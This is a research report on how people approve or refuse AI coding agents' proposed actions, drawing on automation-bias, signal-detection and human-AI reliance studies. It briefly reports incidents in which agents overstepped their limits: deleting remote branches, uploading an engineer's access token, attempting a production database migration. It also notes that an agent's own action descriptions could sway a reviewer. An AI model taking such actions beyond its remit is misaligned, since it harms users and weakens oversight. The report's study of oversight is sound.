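# Human approval of AI actions under time pressure: what automation-bias research predicts

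## What a person does when approving an AI's action

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing or deleting files, and sending messages. Many agents stop at certain points, called approval steps, where a person must allow or refuse the next action before the work continues. Programmers encounter approval steps often, because an agent that can write and test software on their machines can also do a lot of damage to those machines.

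### One approval step from start to finish

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because Anthropic documents its prompts in detail. Suppose a programmer has asked the agent to fix a bug. The agent has changed some code and now proposes a command, `npm test`, to run the program's tests. Before the command runs, the software around the AI model checks it against rules that block commands, then rules that require the programmer's approval, then rules that allow commands. Most commands that only read, such as listing the contents of a folder, run without approval. If no rule determines whether the command can run, the agent stops and a prompt appears.

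The short prompt contains a description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, a note that the command requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can answer yes; yes, with no further questions about commands of this kind; yes, with an automated reviewer taking over later approvals; or no. If the programmer answers with a plain yes, the command runs and the agent continues from the result. A plain no blocks the command and ends the agent's turn, but if the programmer types a reason, the agent receives it and carries on, possibly with a different approach. The "no further questions" answer has the widest effect, because the software saves it as a rule for that project and applies it in later sessions.

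The model supplies the description that accompanies a command, according to Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build their own agents on the same software. The plain-English line that a hurried person is most likely to read is therefore the agent's own account of what it is about to do. Anthropic's engineers deliberately withheld such text from their automated reviewer, though human approvers see it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives only the user's messages and the bare actions, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision.

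An approval request can stay open indefinitely, according to the developers' guide, and the agent stays paused until the programmer answers. In *Let the Agent Do It*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, then surveyed 115, and found that the time pressure comes from the person's own circumstances. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). These findings are self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they review requests.

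### Advice, approval and supervision

Approving actions is easy to confuse with two other jobs people do alongside automated systems, and much of the older research is about those jobs.

When a system advises a person, it provides information or a recommendation, and the person then decides and acts. For example, a doctor might look at a program's suggested diagnosis before prescribing treatment. If the doctor does nothing, no treatment results from the suggestion.

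Aviation researchers call approval "management-by-consent", which means the automation cannot act until the person explicitly agrees. Doing nothing blocks the action and delays the task.

In supervision, or management-by-exception, the system starts actions on its own and the person stops the bad ones. Doing nothing amounts to agreement, because the action goes ahead. Dekker and Woods studied this role in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* through proposals for air traffic control that would give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and leave the controller to manage the exceptions. A driver who supervises an automated car has much the same role.

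In principle, approval is safer than supervision, because nothing goes ahead until the approver presses yes, whereas a supervisor whose attention wanders lets harm through. But the work stops until the prompt is answered, so the approver always has a reason to answer it, and answering yes gets the work moving again.

Pilots recognised the trade-off before coding agents existed. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management-by-consent, and most often gave control as the reason. High time pressure, high workload and low task criticality shifted their preference towards letting the automation act first. This is sensible for tasks that matter little, but riskier when pilots give up the veto because they have no time to use it, as 78.2% of them said that automation had at some point surprised them. Olson and Sarter (2001) then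 tested the approver's job directly in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, and examined how time pressure, conflict type and display design affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about what the machine proposed.

Users of coding agents also move between roles, sometimes within an afternoon. They may start by approving each command and shift to supervising without formally deciding to. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works, 52.3% said they check the result at the end, and 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring.

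### The four outcomes of an approval

A proposal is either harmful or harmless, and the person either allows or refuses it. Here, a harmful proposal is one that the person should refuse, either because it does damage or because it goes beyond what they asked for. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Whether the command was harmful depended on what the user had wanted, which nobody could tell from the command alone.

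The table fills in the four outcomes with invented counts for a reviewer who answers 1,000 prompts, 20 of them harmful.

| | Person allows | Person refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposal | 5 (the harm goes through) | 15 (the person catches the harm) | 20 |
| Harmless proposal | 925 (the work goes on) | 55 (the person blocks sound work) | 980 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer refuses, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer refuses, here 55 out of 980, or 5.6%. The base rate is the share of all proposals that are harmful, here 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Over-reliance on the agent means allowing a harmful proposal, and under-reliance means refusing a harmless one.

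Even this fairly sharp reviewer is usually wrong when refusing. Only 15 of the 70 refusals, about one in five, were of harmful proposals. Harmful proposals are so rare that even a small error rate on the 980 harmless ones produces more mistaken refusals than there are harmful proposals to catch.

The share of prompts that people approve is a poor measure of how well they catch harmful actions. The reviewer in the table allows 930 of the 1,000 proposals, or 93%, the same share that Anthropic reports for users of Claude Code. A second reviewer who catches just one of the 20 harmful proposals and refuses 69 harmless ones would also allow 930, but with a catch rate of 5%.

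Engineers often report a false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that get through, which is 100% minus the catch rate. Their false-positive rate is the same as the false refusal rate. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the reviewer missed 17% of them, a catch rate of 83%. On 10,000 ordinary actions, its false refusal rate was 0.4%. The company concedes that switching to the automated reviewer is "arguably a regression" for someone who now approves every action carefully. That may well be right, but it rests on an assumption about how much a careful person catches.

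### Why organisations ask for sign-off

The most obvious reason to require approval is to prevent harm. Besides the deleted branches, Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to migrate a production database, which is one that a live service depends on. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, meaning that the agent took more initiative in pursuing the task than the user had intended. A person who understood the proposed actions could have stopped them at the approval prompt.

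Sign-off also gives the action an owner, someone who said yes and can explain why if something goes wrong. This reason is independent of the first. An approver who cannot tell what a command does can still be blamed for it, even though their approval made the action no safer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt. Unusually for a statute, the article also names a psychological bias. It says overseers must be able to remain aware of "automation bias", which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically,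 or too much, on a system's output.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. The powers to override and to stop a system suit advice and supervision at least as well as approval, and the clause on automation bias singles out systems that provide information or recommendations. The rule on remote biometric identification comes closest to requiring approval. Under that rule, the organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum may be exempt.

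These duties also do not apply yet. Lawmakers had set 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products. The Annex III uses include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A coding agent working on ordinary software would not normally fall into either category.

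*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act places the duty to enable awareness of the bias on providers, and that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes. Time pressure is one example of context. A provider can warn about over-reliance, but the employer decides how many approvals one person has to get through in an hour.

### Where the research comes from

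The worry behind that clause long predates AI agents and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, particularly research on cockpits, industrial control rooms and alarm systems. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983), is the classic statement. Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator to check that the automation is working and take over when it fails. Laboratory studies had already shown that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Operators also stop monitoring a system properly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. And if the computer is used because it weighs more factors faster than a person can, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen,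 so Bainbridge called monitoring it "an impossible task".

Not all of this applies to approval prompts. A prompt interrupts the approver and requires an answer, so the approver doesn't have to watch a quiet display for faults. Another of Bainbridge's observations fits better. Plants sometimes made operators keep a written log of readings to force them to pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Pressing yes takes even less effort, so people may also do it without noticing what they are approving.

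In aviation, the pilot's work moved from flying the aircraft to monitoring the systems that fly it. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that wrong control actions then became rarer, while failures to step in became more common. In some crashes, the crew entered an instruction that looked right to them but that the machine carried out differently. Near Strasbourg in January 1992, the crew of an Airbus A320 tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees. The autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway. People who approve an AI's commands face a similar difficulty, since the same command can be harmless in a test folder and destructive on a live server.

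Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined the terms the field still uses. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the real danger is. Abuse is when designers and managers introduce automation without due regard for its effect on human performance. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of each of the two main failures, misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their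 benefit.

At an approval prompt, misuse means approving a harmful proposal and disuse means refusing a harmless one. Refusing more proposals across the board reduces misuse but increases disuse, and refusing fewer does the opposite. The important questions are whether people, who are often in a hurry, approve and refuse an agent's actions according to how likely each is to be sound, and how far we can use sixty years of research on pilots, plant operators and drivers to predict when they will fail to.

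## What calibrated reliance is and how far people achieve it

A person's reliance on an AI agent is calibrated if they accept proposals that are likely to be right and refuse those that are likely to be wrong, given how bad each kind of mistake would be. People can fall short by refusing too many or too few proposals overall, or by misjudging which ones to refuse.

A reviewer can refuse the right share of proposals and still miss almost all the harmful ones. Suppose 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the reviewer refuses 1% of all proposals at random. In every 10,000 proposals, the reviewer would catch on average only one of the 100 harmful ones. Urging the reviewer to be more suspicious would produce more refusals, but still only about 1% of the refused proposals would be harmful.

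Researchers who study AI advice usually focus on which cases people rely on it in. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how experiments measure reliance, gives the common definition that people rely appropriately when they adopt AI advice only if it is correct, or when they can tell correct advice from incorrect. This definition is hard to apply fairly because people have to decide before they know the outcome. Someone who approves a command that is safe 999 times in 1,000 has not judged badly the one time it is unsafe, if nothing about the command indicated the danger.

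Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they ignore the AI too much. Yet when researchers count the errors in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow the AI too much.

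### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues solve this by measuring the two failures separately. They count only cases where the person's own judgement differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, nobody can tell which one the person followed. The reliance level is the share of these disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each side is right in cases of that kind, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. A person over-relies if their reliance level is higher than the ideal decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower.

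In an invented example, a doctor and a diagnostic program disagree about 100 patients. In 50 of them the suspected disease is common, and the program is right 90% of the time. In the other 50 the disease is rare, and the doctor is right 70% of the time. Always following the program would give 60 correct diagnoses, and always following the doctor would give 40. The better of these, 60, is the "rational baseline". The ideal decision-maker follows the program on common diseases and the doctor on rare ones, and gets 80 right, the "rational benchmark". So combining the two can add at most 20 correct diagnoses to the baseline.

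The actual doctor follows the program for 40 of the patients with common diseases and 20 of those with rare ones, and can expect to get 64 diagnoses right, 16 short of the benchmark. The doctor follows the program 60 times in all, 10 more than is ideal. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow it 60 times would do so for all 50 common cases and only 10 rare ones, and would get 76 right. The doctor therefore loses four diagnoses by following the program too often and another 12 by following it for the wrong patients.

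Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and express each as a share of the most that combining could add:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best score at the person's reliance level) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (best score at the person's reliance level − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

For the doctor, these are 4/20 = 0.2 and 12/20 = 0.6. Counting the loss in diagnoses matters because a reliance level far from the ideal does little harm when the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right.

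When Guo and colleagues applied the method to published experiments, they sometimes reached a different diagnosis from the original researchers. In one experiment, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve people's performance, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations made them rely on the AI too much. The participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on, so advice to trust it less would hardly have helped.

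In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do barely better than chance and the AI was right 87% of the time. Participants in almost every group would have done better by always following the AI. Even the ideal decision-maker gained only slightly from also having the participants' opinions, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

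The main calculation in these reanalyses is generous to the ideal decision-maker, which in effect learns from the outcomes of the same cases it is scored on. Guo and colleagues repeated the work with a stricter method and reached the same conclusions.

Their framework fits approval prompts less well than it fits advice, because it requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. Someone asked to approve a command usually hasn't formed a view about what the agent should do next.

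### Signal detection: sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, draws a similar distinction using only a record of which proposals were harmful and which the reviewer refused.

*Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* introduces the idea with a commuter who looks at the sky each morning to decide whether to cycle or drive. Rainy days tend to start darker than dry days, but some dark mornings stay dry and some bright ones turn wet. Whatever level of darkness the commuter chooses as the cutoff for driving, they will sometimes drive on a dry day and sometimes cycle in the rain. The best cutoff depends on how much rainy and dry days overlap in morning darkness, how often it rains, and how much each outcome matters.

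A reviewer at an approval prompt has a similar problem. Each proposal looks dangerous to some degree, and a command that wipes a disk looks far more dangerous than one that lists files. Harmful proposals look more dangerous than harmless ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The theory represents the apparent danger of each group's proposals as a bell curve, and in its simplest form both curves are equally wide. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion is the level of apparent danger at which the reviewer starts to refuse.

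Nobody can observe these impressions, but both quantities follow from the reviewer's decisions:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1, z(98%) is about 2 and z(2%) is about −2. A reviewer who refuses harmful and harmless proposals equally often has a d′ of 0, however many they refuse. One who catches 99% of harmful proposals and refuses 1% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 4.7. The criterion c is 0 when it lies midway between the two peaks. The reviewer needs more evidence of danger before refusing when c is positive, and less when it is negative.

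The table compares two reviewers who each answer 1,000 prompts, 10 of them harmful. The numbers are illustrative except for the 13.6% catch rate, which comes from a test reported by the software developer Willison. In that test, 1,053 paid testers encountered a dangerous command planted among ordinary ones.

| | Weak reviewer | Sharp reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 90% |
| False refusal rate | 3% | 2% |
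| Harmful actions allowed, out of 10 | 8.6 | 1 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 990 | 29.7 | 19.8 |
| Share of all actions approved | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| Criterion (c) | 1.5 | 0.4 |

For the weak reviewer, z(13.6%) is −1.10 and z(3%) is −1.88, so d′ is −1.10 + 1.88, or about 0.8. For the sharp reviewer, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(2%) is −2.05, so d′ is about 3.3.

The weak reviewer lets through almost nine harmful actions for every one the sharp reviewer lets through, yet their approval rates are nearly the same, so the approval rate does not show whether review works. When only 1% of actions are harmful, catching all of them instead of none lowers the approval rate by just one percentage point. To measure d′, an organisation has to know which actions were harmful, for instance because it planted them.

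A single d′ can also mislead, because some harmful commands are obvious to anyone who reads them and others look exactly like routine work. A reviewer may catch all of the obvious ones and none of the disguised ones, and a middling d′ would not describe their performance on either kind. The same reviewer's d′ also changes with what the prompt shows and how long they spend on it. Hurrying can lower d′ and shift the criterion.

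### Where to set the threshold

Given a reviewer's sensitivity, there is a best place for the criterion. If the aim is simply to be right as often as possible, *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* gives the formula, which in the terms of an approval step is

best c = ln(harmless share ÷ harmful share) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. When the two kinds of mistake have different costs, the ratio inside the brackets also has to be multiplied by the cost of a needless refusal and divided by the cost of a missed harm.

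If 1% of actions are harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ratio is 99 and its logarithm is about 4.6. The sharp reviewer's best criterion is then about 1.4. Out of every 1,000 actions, they would catch 61% of the 10 harmful ones and refuse only about one of the 990 harmless ones. The weak reviewer's best criterion is about 5.9, so high that they would almost never refuse anything. A weak reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should approve every prompt, and would be right 99% of the time.

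The two errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose that a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. The severity of harm then offsets its rarity, and the best criterion for both reviewers is 0. The sharp reviewer would catch 95% of the harmful actions and refuse 47 harmless ones. The weak reviewer would catch 65% and refuse 344 harmless ones. That is more than a third of the agent's sound work, and few people would tolerate it for long.

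We can measure the effect of each failing by counting a needless refusal as one unit of loss and a missed harm as 99. The weak reviewer in the table has a loss of 885 units per 1,000 actions. Moving the criterion to the best place reduces this to 688. The sharp reviewer's loss is 119, even with a criterion that is slightly off. A better criterion therefore helps the weak reviewer somewhat, but being better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones would help far more.

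People adjust their criterion less than they should when the base rate or the consequences of errors change. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol β for the ratio of likelihoods at the criterion. At an approval step, a reviewer should refuse less often if harm is rare and more often if it would be severe. A reviewer who under-reacts to both could refuse too much or too little, depending on which they neglect more.

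### Combining an aid's verdict with one's own

So far this report has assumed that the reviewer judges each proposal only on its own merits. A sensible reviewer also takes into account that the system making the proposals is usually right. Most research on how people do this has used decision aids, which are systems that give a verdict on each case before the person decides.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared people's performance with several models of how someone might combine the two judgements. Under optimal weighting, the person averages their own evidence with the aid's and gives more weight to whichever source is more sensitive. If the two make their errors independently, the sensitivity of the pair is

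d′ of the pair = √(d′ of the person² + d′ of the aid²)

A person with a d′ of 2 and an aid with a d′ of 3 could therefore reach a combined d′ of √13, or about 3.6. This is the best any combination of the two can do, but reaching it requires an aid that shows how strong its evidence is as well as which way it points.

The contingent criterion model requires only a yes or no from the aid. The person still makes their own judgment, but the aid's answer changes how much evidence of danger they need before refusing. If a 93% reliable aid reports danger, the odds of danger are already 93 to 7, so the person should refuse unless the proposal looks very safe. If the aid reports no danger, the person should refuse only if they see strong evidence of danger.

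The remaining models are cruder. Under "best decides", the person works out whether they or the aid is more sensitive and always goes with that one. Under probability matching, the person sides with the aid in disagreements as often as the aid is right, so 93% of the time for a 93% reliable aid. Under the coin-flip model, the person sides with the aid in half of the disagreements.

In three experiments with 113 participants in total, Bartlett and McCarley showed people images made of random blue and orange dots and asked which colour was dominant. The task was hard because the split was only 52% to 48%. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time, and the instructions told them this figure. They had no time limit and learned after every image whether they had been right.

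The next table gives the sensitivity each model predicts for a person with a d′ of 2, close to the participants' unaided level, and an aid with a d′ of 3. The last column shows how much each model's predictions exceeded the participants' actual d′ across the three experiments.

| Model | Predicted d′ (illustrative) | Prediction minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| Contingent criterion, set ideally | 3.3 | 0.69 |
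| Best decides | 3.0 | 0.29 |
| Probability matching | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| Coin flip | 2.4 | −0.27 |

The aid raised participants' accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, but they would have been right 93% of the time if they had ignored the images and copied the aid. Coin flipping was the only way of using the aid that would have been clearly worse than what they did.

Probability matching came closest to the participants' sensitivity, but they probably weren't using it, because it predicts much larger shifts in their criterion than the data show. Bartlett and McCarley think it more likely that people used a contingent criterion and moved it too little. The participants' average criterion was −0.54 after one of the aid's verdicts and 0.60 after the other, about half the best values of −1.19 and 1.19. An alternative model, in which each person agrees with the aid at their own fixed rate, fitted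 the data equally well. Bartlett and McCarley consider it less plausible because those rates would have to be spread evenly from never to always.

In two of the experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, so participants could have overruled it only when that evidence was weak. They benefited no more from the aid than participants who saw only "blue" or "orange". Awarding points for correct answers did not noticeably help either.

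In a follow-up, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley (2021) tested aids that were 60%, 85% and 96% reliable. Only the 85% and 96% aids improved performance, yet people used them very inefficiently, while their use of the 60% aid was near-optimal. This is because ignoring a poor aid loses almost nothing. With optimal weighting, a 60% reliable aid could raise the sensitivity of someone with a d′ of 2 only to about 2.06, whereas a 96% reliable aid could raise it to about 4.0. People seem to discount aids out of habit, and so miss out on a larger improvement when the aid is better.

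These experiments apply only partly to approval prompts. The participants' aid gave a verdict that changed from image to image, whereas an agent that proposes an action always implies that the action is fine. The reviewer therefore learns nothing from the proposal about this case beyond how often the agent's proposals are harmful in general. The images were also split evenly between the two colours, and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The finding that people underuse a good aid may not hold where harm is rare and agreeing is the quickest way to get on with the work.

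### How misuse and disuse change with reliability

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used a task closer to approval. In each of 120 missions, 193 participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and participants had up to 60 seconds to accept it or switch to Plan B. The program was right on either 65% or 90% of missions. Participants knew roughly how reliable it was and saw after each mission whether it had been right. Some saw only the program's scores (medium transparency), while others also saw how it had worked them out (high transparency).

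Besides accepting or rejecting each plan, people had to judge whether the program's information was accurate, and accepting a good plan counted as correct only if they got that judgment right too. On this measure, people with the 90% program correctly accepted 93% of its good plans, against 88% for people with the 65% program. The difference appeared only under medium transparency. When people could see the program's working, they accepted good plans equally often with either program, so the extra information prevented the disuse that comes with a less reliable system.

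Misuse, accepting bad plans, did not follow the same pattern. Across all participants, the share of bad plans that people rejected did not depend significantly on the program's reliability. Under high transparency, however, it fell from 76% with the 65%-reliable program to 65% with the 90%-reliable program. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who had come to expect good plans looked less closely at the program's working. That would fit other research on highly reliable automation, but the evidence here is weak because each person saw at most a dozen bad plans with the 90%-reliable program, and the drop appeared in only one of the two transparency conditions.

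Either way, these participants rejected far more bad proposals than the weak reviewer in the worked example. They had trained for the task, had nothing else to do, and were instructed to check the information every time. People answering approval prompts seldom have any of these advantages.

### Under-reliance on good advice

Discussions of human oversight tend to focus on people who accept too much, but there is also plenty of evidence of people accepting too little. Psychologists call it "algorithm aversion" when people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, even with evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

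*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest collection of data on how well people calibrate their reliance on AI. It reanalyses ten sets of experimental data, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. People adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

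People rejected 80% of the wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the right advice. Berger and colleagues analyze this with signal detection, where d′ measures how well people tell correct advice from incorrect. On the pooled figures, d′ is only about 0.4, and the criterion shows a clear bias toward rejecting advice. When people and the AI disagreed, people ended up right about 52% of the time, but they would have been right about 62% of the time if they had always given way to the AI.

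Berger and colleagues propose an alternative in which the person and the AI judge independently, and the person never sees the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. This gives a d′ of about 0.5, barely higher than for people who received advice. Most of the improvement therefore came from siding with the AI more often, and little from better recognizing when it was right. In an approval setting, siding with the AI means letting an action run, so the same shift would let more harmful actions through.

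Berger and colleagues had to estimate how often people changed their minds in four of the ten datasets by comparing separate groups with and without advice, so the percentages are less exact than they look. People resisted correct advice in all ten datasets, so the general finding does not depend on these four.

Professional training may improve calibration. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, although Kahn and colleagues caution that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

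Kahn and colleagues also describe a case where rejecting good information was disastrous. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Refusing an agent's action is usually much less dramatic. People may also be less reluctant to follow the AI at an approval prompt, because an approver often hasn't already formed their own answer. The participants in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, and in six of Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, had first judged each case for themselves, so following the AI could mean giving up their own answer.

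### People and AI together, compared with either alone

A person who uses AI well should do at least as well as the better of the two alone, since they can leave the job to the AI or ignore it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, tested this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They distinguish augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, where they also do better than the AI alone. On average, they found augmentation but no synergy.

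Most of the AI in those experiments was older software that classified or predicted things. To keep up with newer systems, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built a set of AI agents, described in *AutoAnalysis*, that search for new experiments, extract the numbers and update the result. Their analysis covers only generative AI, and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is the difference in average performance between two conditions, divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples (Hedges' g).

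| Comparison | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

AI improves people's performance by about half a standard deviation, conventionally considered a medium-sized effect. But people and AI together do about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. Working with AI helped people a great deal when the AI alone was stronger than they were, but did not clearly help when they were stronger.

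The −0.35 estimate is based on much less evidence than the other figure, 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured how the AI performed alone. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to −0.18. Excluding eight outlying experiments shrinks the estimate to −0.20, so the apparent decline since 2024 may not be real. The experiments also vary enormously, and some measure speed while others measure accuracy or creativity. The AI agents may have made mistakes in reading the papers. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, although a second AI system from a different developer rechecked the numbers in 30 papers and found no wrong figures.

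We cannot tell from a negative g whether people followed the AI too much or too little. They may have overruled good answers from an AI that is usually better than they are, or accepted bad answers from one that is usually worse. The value can also be negative when people follow the AI about as often as they should but in the wrong cases, as Guo and colleagues found in the law-test experiment.

Agents do not necessarily do better without approval steps. In that setting, "the AI alone" means an agent that runs every action it proposes. The case for approval rests on preventing the few actions that do serious damage, but one disaster in a thousand actions barely changes an average performance score.

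### Whether people learn how reliable an AI is

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people become calibrated with experience. Each participant answered 30 hard questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant's group. The researchers then measured how often the assistant persuaded people in the fifth.

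When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned how far to trust the assistant. A previously helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback they learned nothing useful. The helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistant from the start and cut back only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

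Participants showed no sign of algorithm aversion here. In a further experiment with feedback, they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The difference from Berger and colleagues' results may come from the format, since an assistant that argues its case in conversation is more persuasive than one that gives only an answer. Jones and colleagues found the same when they replaced the conversation with a one-line hint.

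Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's and Gegoff and colleagues' experiments got feedback after every decision. People who approve an agent's actions get much less, and most of it comes from approved actions that appear to have worked. A refused action never runs, so the reviewer seldom finds out whether it would have been harmless. An approved action may do damage, such as leaking a password, that nobody notices for months.

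## Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

A reviewer who rarely finds out about mistakes has little reason to keep looking for them. Human-factors researchers name two lapses that can follow. Automation bias is relying on a system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, and so repeating the system's errors. Complacency is checking the system less often than its failure rate and the stakes warrant.

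Complacency is harder to demonstrate. An experimenter can count the failures people miss, but can't call those people complacent without also defining how much checking would have been enough.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, largely through cockpit research. In a flight-simulator study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors people make when they rely on automated cues as a mental shortcut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

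The errors take two forms. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation from the system, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Suppose an agent describes a command as "Remove temporary files", but the command would also delete a folder of customer records. A programmer who approves it because of the description makes an error of commission. Now suppose the programmer has a tool that highlights dangerous commands, and the tool fails to highlight this one. If the programmer doesn't read the command because it isn't highlighted, that is an error of omission.

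Over-reliance does not always involve automation bias. For example, a programmer might read a whole command and still approve it because they don't know what one of its options does. Telling that person to pay more attention would not help. Alberdi (2009), writing about alerting systems, argues that the word "over-reliance" can encourage misunderstandings about why people make these errors. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

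### What people miss when they have an aid

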